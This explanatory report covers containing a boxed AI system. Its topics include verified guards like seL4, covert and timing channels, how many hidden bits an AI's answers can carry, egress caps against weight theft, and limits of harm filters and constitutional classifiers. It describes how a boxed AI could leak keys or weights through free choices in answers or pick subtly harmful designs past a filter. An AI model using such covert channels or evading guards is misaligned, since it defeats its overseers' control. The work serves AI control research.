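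Full robustness requires someone trusted to choose the content. For example, the company could use its own program to count the patients who improved on a drug, and publish that figure without letting the boxed system touch it. This is Lampson's masking again, so it doesn't help when the company needs the system to invent a compound.

For integrity, the corresponding operation is *endorsement*, in which a trusted component starts treating untrusted data as trustworthy. A guard endorses a pump controller when it clears the program for installation. Programming-language researchers can prove that only the designated component can endorse data, and that an attacker cannot trigger an endorsement by another route. Whether an endorsement is justified depends on the test the component applies, which someone has to supply.

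### The seL4 proof

Most proofs about information flow concern simplified models. The strongest practical result concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program that controls memory, processor time and communication for everything else on a computer. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues completed a proof, described in the paper *seL4*, that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code satisfy a form of intransitive noninterference.

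The kernel divides a computer into partitions. Its configuration determines which partitions may send information to which others, and can make a connection one-way. Box, Guard and Outside could each occupy a partition, with no direct connection between Box and Outside. Murray and colleagues proved that a partition's contents can depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler, and partitions that the policy allows to influence it, directly or through intermediaries. The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is hostile, works together, and has access to the code and configuration of the whole system.

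The property is slightly weaker than Rushby's because it keeps a partition's contents secret from other partitions, but not the fact that the partition has run. The kernel runs partitions in a fixed order for fixed periods, and every partition may know this schedule.

Murray and colleagues first proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel, then carried it over to the C code using an earlier proof that the code does only what the specification allows. They estimate that this reduced the effort about tenfold. A computer program checked every step. The new work took 51 person-months and 27,756 lines of proof, on top of about 25 person-years for the earlier proof.

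The work also uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The kernel removes a shared object when the last partition with access gives it up, so when one partition gave up its access, the result could reveal whether another still had access. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare access right that no partition can delete. Another channel involved interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a response. The team required the system to turn off all interrupts except the timer, so programs have to check their devices regularly instead.

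These requirements are conditions of the theorem, so it does not cover a system that someone sets up differently. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further conditions for the kernel's proofs:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a correct initial state.
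- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.

The last condition matters for a guard because network cards commonly write directly to memory. Under current guidance, developers must verify the drivers for such devices. The 2013 proof also had to rely on the assumption that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled program directly.

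The kernel's record suggests how much the assumptions matter. According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, testing and use have revealed no failure of functional correctness in verified code since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including start-up and hardware-handling code. The project also warns that not every version of the kernel has every proof, so a buyer has to check the exact configuration.

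The developers have tried to apply the work to guards. In 2014, Trustworthy Systems announced in *Verified information flow security* a project with Australia's defence science agency to build a cross-domain device on seL4.

### The exclusion of timing

The 2013 theorem does not cover timing. Programs that take turns on one processor share its caches, small stores of recently used data that speed up repeated access. One program's activity can therefore affect how fast the next one runs, and the formal model does not include these delays. The seL4 project acknowledges that the hardware has channels missing from its model, so the proof that secrets do not leak holds only for the channels the model includes. Murray and colleagues doubted that designers could fully remove timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and expected them to reduce the leakage rate according to the risk.

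Later research has been more encouraging, provided that the hardware has the necessary instructions. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a method called time protection. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches, clears the smaller ones whenever it switches partitions, and makes every switch take the same length of time. The x86 and Arm processors tested lacked instructions to clear some of their hidden state. An experimental processor that Sison's group developed with ETH Zürich has those instructions.

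The proof that seL4 provides time protection is still unfinished. In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* (2023), Sison and four co-authors defined time protection mathematically and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. In a September talk, *Where are we with time protection*, Sison (2026) reports progress on the seL4 proof and presents new one-way connections between partitions that are meant to have no timing channel in either direction. Verifying those connections is a further step. Sison explains in the slides that the earlier proofs used "all or nothing" policies, in which one partition's permission to influence another covered everything it had. A software data diode needs a finer policy that lets a message through but not the traces its sender leaves in the caches.

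A company with a boxed AI system can avoid part of this problem by running Box, Guard and Outside on three computers joined by optical diodes, so that they share no processor caches. Proctor and Neumann recommended a similar approach for classified systems in 1992, with special equipment connecting processors that each work at a single level of secrecy. The box can still choose when to send each item, but the guard can hide those choices by releasing items at fixed times. A verified kernel would then be most useful inside the guard, where several filters might share one processor.

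### From the kernel to the filter

Even with a perfect kernel, someone still has to show that the guard program works. That involves three claims, which a proof can support to different degrees.

The seL4 theorem supports the claim that nothing goes around the guard, within the theorem's assumptions. The claim holds whatever software the partitions contain, so it does not depend on the guard program being correct. But like a diode's guarantee, it depends on the company adding no other path.

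The next claim is that the guard applies its filter correctly to every item. Ordinary program verification can prove this for small programs, but Sison explains that a gap remains for programs running on seL4. These programs rely on kernel requests such as "wait until a message arrives", which the reference manual describes in English. The kernel's proofs do not yet establish that the requests behave as described. Other researchers had verified the main loop of a support library for seL4 programs by assuming that the requests do. Sison's group has nearly finished the missing proofs for some examples and expects to extend them to more requests.

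The remaining claim is that whatever passes the filter is harmless. Proving this requires a mathematical definition of "harmless", which none of the models above contains. Rushby's machine treats a medicine and a poison as two values in a cell. Engineers can sometimes write a narrower definition for a particular task. For example, they might require that a pump never deliver more than five millilitres an hour, and reject any controller that lacks a computer-checkable proof that it obeys this limit. That would exclude overdoses caused by a high flow rate, assuming the pump works as specified. A controller that stopped without warning when the battery ran low would still pass, because it never exceeds the limit.

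## How much hidden information permitted output can carry

Any useful output violates noninterference, so operators also need to measure how much an answer could convey beyond what they asked for. This matters most for preventing the system's own files and secrets from leaking.

### Counting free choices

Suppose the engineers ask for a pump controller and would accept any of four versions that work equally well. The system's choice of version can convey one of four messages, or two bits, to anyone who knows what each version stands for. In general, a free choice among k equally acceptable outputs carries log₂ k bits. Independent choices multiply the number of possible outputs, so their bits add. Ten choices with four options each give about a million combinations, or 20 bits.

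A guard that checks each controller against the specification would accept all four versions. The choice among them can convey at most two bits, and it reveals nothing about a secret if the system chooses without regard to that secret. A hidden message also needs a person or program outside that can read it.

### Capacity and the chance of a correct guess

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If a message X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

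H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss whose result is already known has none. If X is what the sender transmits and Y is what arrives, the information that gets through is H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The channel's *capacity* is the largest amount of information the sender can get through by varying how often it uses each symbol.

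Proctor and Neumann give the example of a slow, noisy channel that delivers one bit every 1,000 seconds, with a 75 per cent chance that each bit is correct. Shannon's formula gives it a capacity of about 0.19 bits per use. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have it sent repeatedly and believe whichever answer arrives more often, which takes about five hours to reach 99 per cent confidence.

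Capacity describes an average over a long period, but an attacker may need only one correct guess. *Min-entropy leakage* measures how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. It equals log₂ of the ratio of the chance after seeing the output to the chance before. If a door code has four random digits and an answer reveals the last one, the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a leakage of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

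The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose the box holds a 256-bit key, a random number that protects encrypted data, and consider two possible faults:

| Fault | Average information revealed | Chance of guessing the key | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the whole key one time in eight, and otherwise nothing | 32 bits | About 1 in 8 | About 253 bits |
| Always reveals the first 32 bits | 32 bits | 1 in 2²²⁴ | 32 bits |

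Shannon's measure gives the same result for both faults, but only the one that occasionally discloses the whole key puts it in real danger. A company protecting a key should therefore measure the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly. For a very large file, the long-run average is more useful, because a thief needs most of the file.

### The Orange Book thresholds

Early security researchers largely judged covert channels by how much overhead closing them would add. Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, suggested a way to close the covert channels that depend on programs being able to detect the passage of time, but doing so seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, 2007, *Confinement*). He expected that closing storage channels would add little overhead, but Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement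 Problem*, replied that one of the rules Lipner relied on to close them could itself open a new channel.

The US Defense Department later set thresholds in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. One of its chapters, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, uses three figures:

- A channel that carries more than 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the guideline's writers thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device printed it.
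- A channel that carries less than one bit per second is acceptable in most settings, given the large potential cost of slowing it further.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The required analysis depended on the system's class. For class B2, developers had to look for covert storage channels and estimate their rates. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods for the search. Proctor and Neumann treat one bit per second as a mandatory limit for B2 designs, but Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls that the figures were only ever guidelines.

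These figures offer little protection for a key. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key can leak in less than five minutes. At one bit every ten seconds, the rate at which recording is recommended to begin, it takes about 43 minutes. Millen made the same objection about a 512-bit key. He also noted that the teletypes the 100-bit figure was based on had almost disappeared, while some nearly unavoidable hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second. According to Millen, the cryptographer Robert Morris was asked at a workshop whether anyone had exploited covert channels maliciously, and he answered "Yes".

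Proctor and Neumann objected to the whole approach, arguing that a lower rate delays the loss of a secret without preventing it. They allowed that a slow leak may be tolerable if the secret expires before it gets out, as a short-lived military plan might, or if the data has a price and stealing it would cost more than the data is worth.

### When a short message is enough

Moskowitz and Kang showed that capacity can be a badly misleading measure by describing a channel that has zero capacity but still delivers messages without error. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, so sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer, which makes the capacity zero, but a four-bit message still arrives intact after 15 units. A channel that delivers 100 bits at once and then only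 noise also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a *small message criterion* with three parts: the length of the message, the time it takes to leave, and the accuracy with which it arrives. The designers of each system would decide what combination they could tolerate, and could set stricter limits for more sensitive secrets. The company in the earlier example might decide that nobody outside should be able to learn a patient's diagnosis within ten years with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

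*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. A boxed AI system that holds both a key and its own weights belongs in both groups.

### A thousand answers a day

If the boxed system sends 1,000 answers a day and each contains two bits of free choice, it can send at most 2,000 hidden bits a day. The table below compares this with an unfiltered link that carries one megabit per second.

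| What leaves | Size in bits | Hidden in answers | Over the unfiltered link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | One answer | A millionth of a second |
| Encryption key | 256 | 128 answers, or about three hours | Less than a millisecond |
| Page of plain text (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 8 days | 16 milliseconds |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | About 11 million years | About 93 days |

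The limit is very effective against theft of the whole model but hardly slows theft of the key. It also allows the system to send short instructions to a program outside. If that program already has 16 possible instructions, the system can select one with four bits, which takes two answers.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) also conclude that checking AI-generated text can slow bulk theft of model weights but does not prevent the loss of small secrets.

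Two assumptions in the example favour the defender. The first is that the thief needs the full terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100. At a factor of 100, sending them would take less than a day over the unfiltered link and about 110,000 years over the hidden route. The second assumption is that each answer has only two free bits, but a long program or report may have far more. With 1,000 free bits in each answer, sending the uncompressed weights would take about 22,000 years, but the key would fit in a single answer.

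The company can protect the key by replacing it after every 50 answers. At most 100 bits of any one key can then leave while it is in use, and an outsider would still have to guess the other 156. Keeping the key out of the box altogether is safer still. Neither remedy works for a patient's diagnosis, because nobody can replace it and the system may need it for its task.

Counting bits also does little to identify harmful designs. Suppose 1,024 compounds would pass all the chemists' tests, and one of them has a delayed toxic effect. Choosing that compound uses ten bits of free choice, the same as choosing any other. The compound could then cause harm without anyone outside having to decode a message.

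### Outbound limits at AI developers

AI developers limit outbound data mainly to prevent theft of model weights. The same limits would slow a model that tried to send out its own weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed that a simple device cap all data leaving the servers. Because the weights are so large, the cap could protect them even from an attacker who had taken full control of the servers.

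Greenblatt guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that a cap on data leaving the data centre could cheaply force anyone stealing a model's weights to enter in person. The idea depends on the ratio between the size of the weights and the amount of text the model sends to its users. He later found it somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to release smaller models.

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when its *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic if it suggests that someone is stealing the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. The work also had the benefit of making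 the company find out where its data was going.

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic listed these limits first among ten notable security controls and said they were meant to make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The overall security programme was designed to protect against most attackers outside government, but not against nation states or sophisticated insiders. The limits were still among the ten controls in the company's August 2026 risk report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits have known gaps.

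Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported a stricter measure, which now blocks all outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. This leaves a guard fewer routes to watch, but a model that serves customers still needs a permitted route for its answers.

A developer cannot cap outgoing data below the amount customers need, as Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. They estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A cap that let all of that text through a single link would also let a one-terabyte model out in about a day. They propose compressing the text before it leaves, so that the same answers fit under a lower cap.

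*Prevent Exfiltration*, which gives guidance on the SL5 standard, likewise states that a physical cap suits models much larger than the output that has to leave, and that other models need different controls. It also suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

Developers can combine a cap with other rules. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends quotas and fixed formats on every outbound channel. It also recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own.

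The company with the boxed system has an easier task than a developer with millions of customers. If it needs 1,000 programs a day of 400 kilobytes each, it can cap the link at 400 megabytes a day. Even if a thief used every byte to send weights, copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost seven years. A thief who could compress the model a hundredfold would need 25 days, so the company would still want a guard that recognises files that aren't programs.

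Caps on output protect ideas much less than they protect model weights. RAND, the US research organisation, warns that insights into how to build AI models can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations, whereas developers can keep the weights on a few secured servers.

### Rewriting output to remove choices

Operators can also reduce the number of free choices in each answer by having a guard *normalise* it, which means rewriting it so that equivalent versions come out the same. For example, the guard might sort a parts list alphabetically, give every dose in the same unit, and lay out every program in one standard style. Reducing 16 equally good arrangements of a table to one removes four bits of free choice. The engineers lose almost nothing, because they didn't care how the table looked.

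This works only if the guard can recognise versions as equivalent. It cannot merge two pump controllers that use different methods, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. The company could specify the method in advance, but would then lose any better method the system might have found. Similarly, rounding a dose from four significant figures to two removes several bits but may also remove precision that the patient needs.

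A second AI model can paraphrase each prose answer. This removes many of the wording choices that could carry hidden information, but leaves choices of substance, such as which risks a report mentions. The paraphrase may drop a qualification or change a number, and a paraphrased program may not run. The second model also adds to the guard's attack surface.

According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic already has a smaller model shorten some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between tool uses, to stop competitors from training their own models on that text. When Anthropic tested its defences against such copying by training models on transcripts, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber skills, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The tests measured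 how useful the text was for training, so they don't show how much hidden information paraphrasing would remove.

The guard can also reduce capacity by making random changes. For example, it could shuffle a list whose order doesn't matter, which destroys any message in the order. If it can disturb a choice only some of the time, information still gets through, but more slowly. Lampson noted in 1973 that a suitable code can make even a very noisy channel reliable, as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver observes.

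Noise can also slow down honest users. Moskowitz and Kang calculated the effect for a database in which every user must approve an update. A hostile program can signal by rejecting one, and the system can obscure the signal by adding random rejections. With 15 users who each reject an update 10 per cent of the time, a legitimate update needs about five attempts on average. At 20 per cent, it needs about 28.

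Partly reducing the free choice in answers does little to protect a short secret. If normalising cuts the free choice in each of the 1,000 daily answers from two bits to half a bit, leaking the 256-bit key takes 512 answers instead of 128, which is still less than a day's output. To keep the whole key from leaking within a year, the company would have to cut the average to less than a thousandth of a bit per answer.

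## Whether a filter can tell harmful output from harmless

Limits on size and free choice can slow the theft of a large file, but describing a poison takes no more bits than describing a medicine, so a guard has to judge content to stop harmful designs. The third premise is that any guard that passes all the useful output will also pass some harmful output.

### Form and meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which check a text for set patterns, from semantic filters, which classify a text by its meaning or effects. A syntactic filter for the boxed system might accept only a chemical structure and a dose below 50 milligrams for each proposed compound. A short program can check this without error. A semantic filter would have to determine whether the compound harms patients.

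Checks on form can replace judgements about harm only where someone has already made those judgements. A filter that compares each compound with a list of known poisons blocks the poisons on the list and passes all the others. In the strictest version, the guard passes only outputs that people approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this rules out unexpected output but turns the system into a large lookup table. The chemists could ask it to choose among 50 compounds they had already tested, but it could not invent a new one.

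Semantic filters also have to deal with coded meaning. A guard may have to block any text from which the receiver could recover forbidden content, without knowing which codes the receiver can read. Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a guard must either block everything or pass everything, because any text might stand for any other. The proof assumes that the receiver knows the code, so it matters more for secrets leaking to an accomplice than for a harmful medicine, which the chemists make exactly as the design specifies.

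### The undecidability argument

The best-known theoretical argument against containment comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They argue that no procedure can decide in every case whether a program will harm people. The proof borrows a result about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

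1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes and always says correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, performs a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, because T does nothing to the outside world while it runs.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

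To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They also take for granted that "harm" has an exact definition.

A guard does not need the procedure that the proof rules out, because it can reject whatever it cannot verify. For example, it could run T for a million steps and reject the new program unless T finishes in that time and the guard can show that what follows is harmless. This guard never passes the harmful program, but it wrongly rejects some harmless ones, such as a program in which T runs forever and so the harmful act never happens. The theorem implies that every guard that never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones, but it does not show whether losing those programs would matter to the company.

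Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless, because to work on problems like epidemics it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input. That argument is about checking the machine itself, whereas a guard checks only its output, and the company can insist on simple pump controllers however complicated the machine that designs them is. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

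Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidability results do not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, so someone could in principle list every state a program can reach. This makes little practical difference, because one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Even tiny programs can run for an extremely long time. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a theoretical machine with six working states, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop.

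Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a different part of the argument, the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem, which generalises Turing's result, covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program does its work. Two programs might give identical answers, yet one might briefly leave a secret in memory where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem does not cover a property that distinguishes these programs, so Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable remains open, though he suspects it is undecidable. His objection also does not make guarding easier in practice, because a guard would have to check the program's inner workings as well as its answers.

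The theorem therefore supports the third premise only for a guard that must accept arbitrary programs. It does not apply to medicines. Chemists struggle to predict what a new compound will do because they know too little about the human body, and they can learn more through further testing.

### Filters that lack the time or the information

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters on AI systems can face problems that have a solution but take too long to solve.

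Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts, the requests that people send to a model. They show that a model and a source of harmful prompts can exist such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else must square a number t times in a row, and extra computers do not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. A model with enough time can therefore read something that a faster filter cannot.

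The theorem about output matters more for the boxed system. Ball and colleagues represent an answer's real consequences with a "harmfulness oracle", which gives each answer a harm score that neither the model nor the filter can look up. They prove that for any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and an oracle that scores the second model's answers as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, as long as its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is what "efficient" means here.

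Ball and colleagues built this oracle for their proof. An answer counts as harmful because of the solution to a puzzle hidden in it, and medicines and pumps don't cause harm that way. The theorem shows that no single filtering method works for every model and every kind of harm, but the outputs of pump controllers may still be easy to filter. Ball and colleagues admit that their examples are contrived, but they note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had regarded as mainly theoretical.

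The proof also assumes that harmless answers can vary. If the format allows only one acceptable answer, a model can't hide anything in it. The filter in the theorem can never consult the oracle, but the chemists can get limited evidence of a compound's real effects by testing it on cells and animals before giving it to a patient. Ball and colleagues make the related point that acting in the world is sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is.

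Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model would not avoid the problem, because the operators would have to establish that the filter was trustworthy, and if they could, they might as well use it in place of the model. This argument is weaker if checking a design takes less skill than inventing it.

The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. The main prompt theorem and the output theorem both need time-lock puzzles, which researchers can build from RSA numbers like n or from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Another prompt theorem, in which the model shares a secret key with the person writing the prompts, needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

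Nobody has proved these assumptions. The RSA version would fail if someone found a fast way to factor n, because anyone who knows the two primes can take the shortcut. Ball and colleagues note that decades of experience support the RSA assumption, but quantum algorithms break it. They describe the lattice problem behind some newer puzzles as a candidate for security against quantum computers. If an assumption failed, the theorems that depend on it would no longer be proved, but a filter would be no better at recognising a harmful drug.

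### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A guard that judges each item correctly can still miss harm that comes from combining items. Two medicines, for example, may be safe alone but dangerous together. Glukhov and colleagues cite an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each carry out a seemingly innocent task and together poison a person.

The guard could keep a record of everything it has released and check each new item against it, but 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The harm also requires someone to put the parts together. A human misuser needs to know how they fit, which limits the danger. This limit is weaker for the boxed system, because the engineers combine its programs as part of their ordinary work.

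In later work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure how much a series of acceptable answers reveals about a forbidden one. If a person gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀).

For a multiple-choice question with four options, going from 25 to 90 per cent confidence is a leakage of about 1.7 bits. The formula multiplies by p₁, the final confidence, so changes that leave the person unsure count for less. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent are both ninefold, but the first scores 100 times higher.

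In one experiment, small AI models tried to learn the answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from a larger model behind a filter. In biology, asking individually acceptable questions extracted about twice as much information as trying to force a forbidden answer, and the filter flagged those questions less often. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a model's harmless answers carry information about a secret it has correctly refused to reveal.

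Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a guard limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus an amount for any dependence between the answers. If the company wants 1,000 answers to leak at most one bit in total, each answer may leak at most 0.001 bits, ignoring dependence.

One guard that keeps leakage within a set limit sends the real answer with probability t and otherwise sends a blank. Here t is the permitted leakage divided by the most that any answer could leak. If the limit is 0.001 bits and the most revealing answer could leak two bits, t is 0.0005, so the guard sends one real answer in every 2,000. A better guard might let more useful information through, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every guard that keeps to the limit faces a trade-off. The closer an honest user's question is to the forbidden one, the less information the guard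 can let through. For example, a chemist who wants to avoid a toxic reaction needs much the same facts as a poisoner who wants to cause it.

### How well AI classifiers work

The best published evidence on practical filters comes from Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, AI models that classify text as permitted or forbidden. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of rules, the constitution, and had a model generate thousands of examples of each kind of text. They trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. The second rechecks the answer as each piece appears and can stop it partway through.

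Anthropic first tested a prototype against people. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 of the 405 people invited actively took part, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

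In automated tests, an improved version covering only chemical weapons blocked 95 per cent of 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14 per cent for a model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. These figures should not be combined with the results of the human test, because the earlier system that withstood thousands of hours of human effort did not have this low rate of false refusals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

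Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some answers look harmless until one reads the question, so their new classifiers evaluate the two together. In the final system, a test called a probe, which takes very little compute, examines the model's internal calculations during every conversation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The pair works better than either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

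| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

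The final system clearly costs much less than the older one, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per 1,000 attempts, a range that includes the older system's result. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

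Filters from other companies also appear to be improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) states that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

All these tests set human misusers against a filter. None measured whether a filter can stop a model that selects harmful output itself, and several differences make that task harder:

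- A misuser has to ask for something forbidden, which gives the filter a clue. The chemists' request for a medicine is innocent, so any sign of harm must come from the answer.
- The classifiers learn to recognise dangerous knowledge that experts can already describe. A compound with an unknown toxic effect matches none of their examples.
- The tests count an answer as harmful if it gives a person detailed instructions. A faulty controller can do damage without explaining anything to anyone.

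The human testers could make thousands of attempts and see which ones failed. A system behind a diode learns nothing about its rejected designs unless the operators tell it, which favours the guard.

The probe also has the advantage of access to the model's internals, and the theorems of Ball and colleagues concern filters that lack this access. A company could place a probe inside the box, but would then have to protect it from the system it was monitoring. Monitoring may also become less effective as AI systems become more capable, and the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* maps ways this could happen.

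### What the error rates mean in use

The value of a filter depends on how common harmful output is. Suppose the boxed system sends 1,000 answers a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Over 1,000 days it sends a million answers, 100 of them harmful. The middle row of the table uses the rates Sharma and colleagues measured, 95 and 0.38 per cent. The other two rows use invented figures for a looser and a stricter setting.

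| Harmful answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Harmful answers that pass | Harmless answers lost | Share of blocked answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| 95% | 0.38% | 5 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If b is the share of all answers that are harmful, s the share of harmful answers the filter blocks and f the share of harmless answers it blocks, the chance that a blocked answer is harmful is

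bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

At the middle setting, about 40 of every 41 blocked answers are harmless, even though the filter is right more than 99 per cent of the time. This happens because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

Each stricter setting loses more useful answers for every additional harmful one it stops. The middle setting stops 15 more harmful answers than the loose one and loses 3,300 more useful ones, or 220 for each harm prevented. The strict setting stops only four more than the middle one and loses about 46,000 more useful answers, or roughly 11,500 for each harm prevented. The company might accept that loss to prevent a slow-acting poison, but not to prevent a pump fault that engineers would notice and correct.

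Human reviewers can recover some of the harmless answers that the filter blocks. At the middle setting, they would see about four blocked answers a day, including a harmful one every ten or eleven days. They could clear many of the pump controllers by testing them. For a compound that might cause disease years later, they would have little more evidence than the filter had.

In practice the company does not know how many answers are harmful. If one in 100 were harmful, the same middle setting would let 500 harmful answers through instead of five, and most of the blocked answers would be harmful. A sudden rise in confirmed harmful answers would therefore be a reason to stop the system.

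The 95 per cent is also an average over the kinds of attempt the testers made. If the system's harmful designs are mostly of a kind the filter misses, far more than 5 per cent of them will pass. Running the same filter again would not help, because it would make the same mistakes.

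## How cross-domain guards are built, tested and accredited

Governments have relied on automatic filters between classified networks for more than thirty years, although no filter judges every item correctly. Loughry wrote in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (2014), an Oxford doctoral thesis, that "sometimes it is necessary to violate your own security policy." For example, an intelligence agency may forbid data from leaving its secret network but still need to send warnings to an ally. A guard allows such exceptions at a single point, where people can set rules for them, test the guard and record what passes.

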